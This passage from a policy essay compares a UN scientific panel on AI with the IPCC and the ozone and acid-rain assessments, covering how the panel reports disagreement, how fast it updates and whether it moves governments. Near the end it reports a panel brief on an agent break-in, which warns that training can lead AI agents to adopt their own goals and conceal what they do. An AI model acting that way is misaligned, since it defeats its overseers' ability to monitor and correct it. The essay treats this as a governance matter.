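Ho and colleagues suggested following the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is also the UN panel's rule. Morse and colleagues would have gone further on severity by asking a working group to define risk and suggest thresholds at which capabilities become a concern. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that policymakers also need to know which measures are technically feasible and supported by research.

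The UN panel has already moved towards remedies. In its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, it told governments not to wait for a full scientific explanation of such incidents before adding protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*. The advice may be good, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and scientists have no special authority to make it. Agrawala raised the same objection to the limit on warming proposed at Bellagio in 1987.

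However, whether a safeguard works is a factual question. Like the ozone regime's technology panels, an AI panel could report what is feasible and leave the rules to governments. For example, it could report how often a method of monitoring agents catches forbidden behaviour and how much the method costs. Such work would fit the UN panel's mandate and fill a gap, since that panel found little evidence on whether existing rules work.

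If researchers agree on how harm would occur, as they did for ozone depletion, a treaty may be possible even without agreement on how severe the harm would be. Agreement on how harm would occur is more likely for AI-assisted hacking or weapons development than for loss of control, because the route to harm is easier to describe.

The choice of topics also implies a judgement about which risks matter most. The second edition of the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), narrowed its scope to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel gives more space to catastrophe than to existing harms and inequalities, an emphasis that matches some prominent members' research. Pouget and colleagues warned that a report only about advanced risks would frustrate governments more worried about missing out on AI's benefits. Ireland's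 representative had already objected that the first interim Safety Report, in 2024, was too negative in tone.

### Reporting disagreement

The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but its first report contains broad text with a general disclaimer. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views with the evidence for each, and to state its confidence in each finding in standard terms, as the IPCC already does.

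In a paper written before the UN panel existed, Bommasani argues that the problem goes beyond wording, because reports such as Bengio's summarise evidence but no institution brings AI researchers together to form a consensus. He proposes NeurIPS for this role, a leading AI research conference that had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Sceptics would attend, and governments would not choose who took part. But the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, a conflict of interest he thinks its organisers can manage.

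There is also a good argument against displaying every dispute. Companies cited the differences between early reviews of ozone science until Robert Watson brought the scientists together on a single assessment. An AI company or a reluctant government could exploit a dissenting footnote in the same way.

Watson's experience is a good reason to have scientists discuss their differences before they publish. The report should still disclose any that remain, because a reader who later discovers hidden differences will trust the whole report less. The panel could ask members on each side what result would change their minds, which would give sceptics a real role and help researchers decide what to study next.

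Governments' objections should appear separately from scientists'. Morse and colleagues would allow footnotes from states and, if their advisory councils were unanimous, from industry and campaigning groups. If all of these appeared in one document, a reader could easily mistake a diplomatic position for scientific doubt.

A report written in neutral language can still be accused of being political. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems and so obscures who is accountable. He acknowledges that the panel's report elsewhere blames harm on design and deployment decisions, so his complaint is about emphasis.

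### Keeping up with the models

At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete grows three- to eightfold in the year between two UN reports. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, it would grow at least 1,200-fold. Nobody should expect the trend to hold that long, but even so, a report on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that had long since been replaced.

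Morse and colleagues proposed working-group reports with updates after six months. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead supplements its annual report with briefs on particular subjects. It published the first as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

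UNEP withdrew its rapid estimate of Mediterranean pollution because of errors, while the desertification experts' reports reached negotiators too late to matter. A panel can reduce the risks of both error and delay by reviewing findings faster when they are likely to go out of date sooner. A figure for what the best system can do may be out of date within months. The finding that nobody can guarantee an agent will follow instructions could hold for years, and the panel should review it more slowly because governments might base a treaty on it.

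### Where AI differs from pollution

Three features of AI could change the relationship between consensus and rules.

Private developers hold much of the evidence about AI risk. Scientists could measure sulphur in Norway without permission from a British power station, but they may not be able to study the most advanced models until a law gives them access. In that case, some rules will have to come before the consensus, even if no government wants to influence the findings. Governments can compel developers to act. Tucker and colleagues recount how an American order in June 2026 disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days.

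The developers also disagree with each other. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. If a leading company starts to favour international limits, as DuPont did before the Montreal Protocol, researchers will again have to separate its commercial motives from the science.

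Unlike sulphur dioxide, AI also has military value. Haas expects governments to learn their interests from experts, but a government that learns how well AI systems can break into computers may decide to build them faster. A stronger consensus about capabilities could therefore make a treaty less likely. The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses, so the panel cannot assess the systems that governments may guard most closely.

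The most serious AI risks, such as a catastrophe caused by loss of control, have not yet been observed, whereas Norway's rivers were losing their fish before governments signed any agreement. Ho and colleagues warned that governments may have to act before such risks materialise. The UN panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", because the evidence may come too late to use. Climate change in 1990 is the closest parallel, although scientists' range of predicted warming had by then been stable for a decade.

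If governments wait for a disaster, the disaster may produce both the consensus and the rules, and a later historian could wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

### Whether a panel can matter without willing governments

A well-designed panel may still change little if consensus follows political will. When Guterres presented the UN report in July, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His remark assumes that ignorance was the obstacle, but West Germany had the OECD's findings on sulphur for five years before it changed its policy, and it did so because of damage to its own forests.

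The American position on AI is a recent example. An election changed it, and the first full Safety Report, published only weeks before the 2025 Paris summit, did not reverse the change. Bommasani contrasts Vice President Kamala Harris, who promised in 2023 to address the full range of AI risks, with her successor J.D. Vance, who told the summit he was not there to talk about AI safety.

Pouget and colleagues reply that shared scientific understanding has been necessary for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee cooperation. The desertification treaty shows that governments can sign an agreement without such understanding. The claim that it is necessary is more convincing for regimes that work well, since success in the databases of regimes nearly always went with a solid understanding of the problem.

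A better defence of panels is that they teach officials. Jean Ripert credited the IPCC with making the climate convention possible in this way. But officials took part in the IPCC, and the UN panel has no government members. The teaching would have to happen mainly at the annual dialogue, which lasted two days in 2026. That teaching could still help the many countries that do not build advanced AI. The panel's co-chairs intended the report as a common baseline for these countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. It will probably do less for the United States and China, which have their own experts.

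A panel can also be ready when an event creates political will. Watson's ozone assessment was already under way when British scientists reported the hole. West Germany had no comparable assessment of its forests and acted on surveys that its own scientists knew were weak.

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in shows how such preparation can help. On one reading, OpenAI neglected basic security, and companies need to take more care. The panel's more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. If so, governments may need to regulate how companies train their models. A frightened government needs to know which explanation is right, and an existing panel can start work on that question at once.

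The brief came too late to explain the first political response. On the day it appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. By November, 32 states had signed what seems to be the same declaration. The brief, the incidents, or pressure from Norway and Finland could have influenced the ten that joined later.

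The objection would gain support if the governments that back a framework in 2027 are those that already wanted one, and the others back it only after an election, a trade deal or an attack on their own systems. The case for panels would gain support if a government that had shown no interest adopts incident reporting or independent testing after its officials study the panel's work, and internal papers link the two. It would also gain support if, after the next serious incident, governments choose measures the panel had assessed over ones they had proposed themselves.

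Researchers can prepare for this test by recording each government's position before the panel's next report in May 2027. Historians of acid rain and ozone had to reconstruct governments' positions from files and memoirs.
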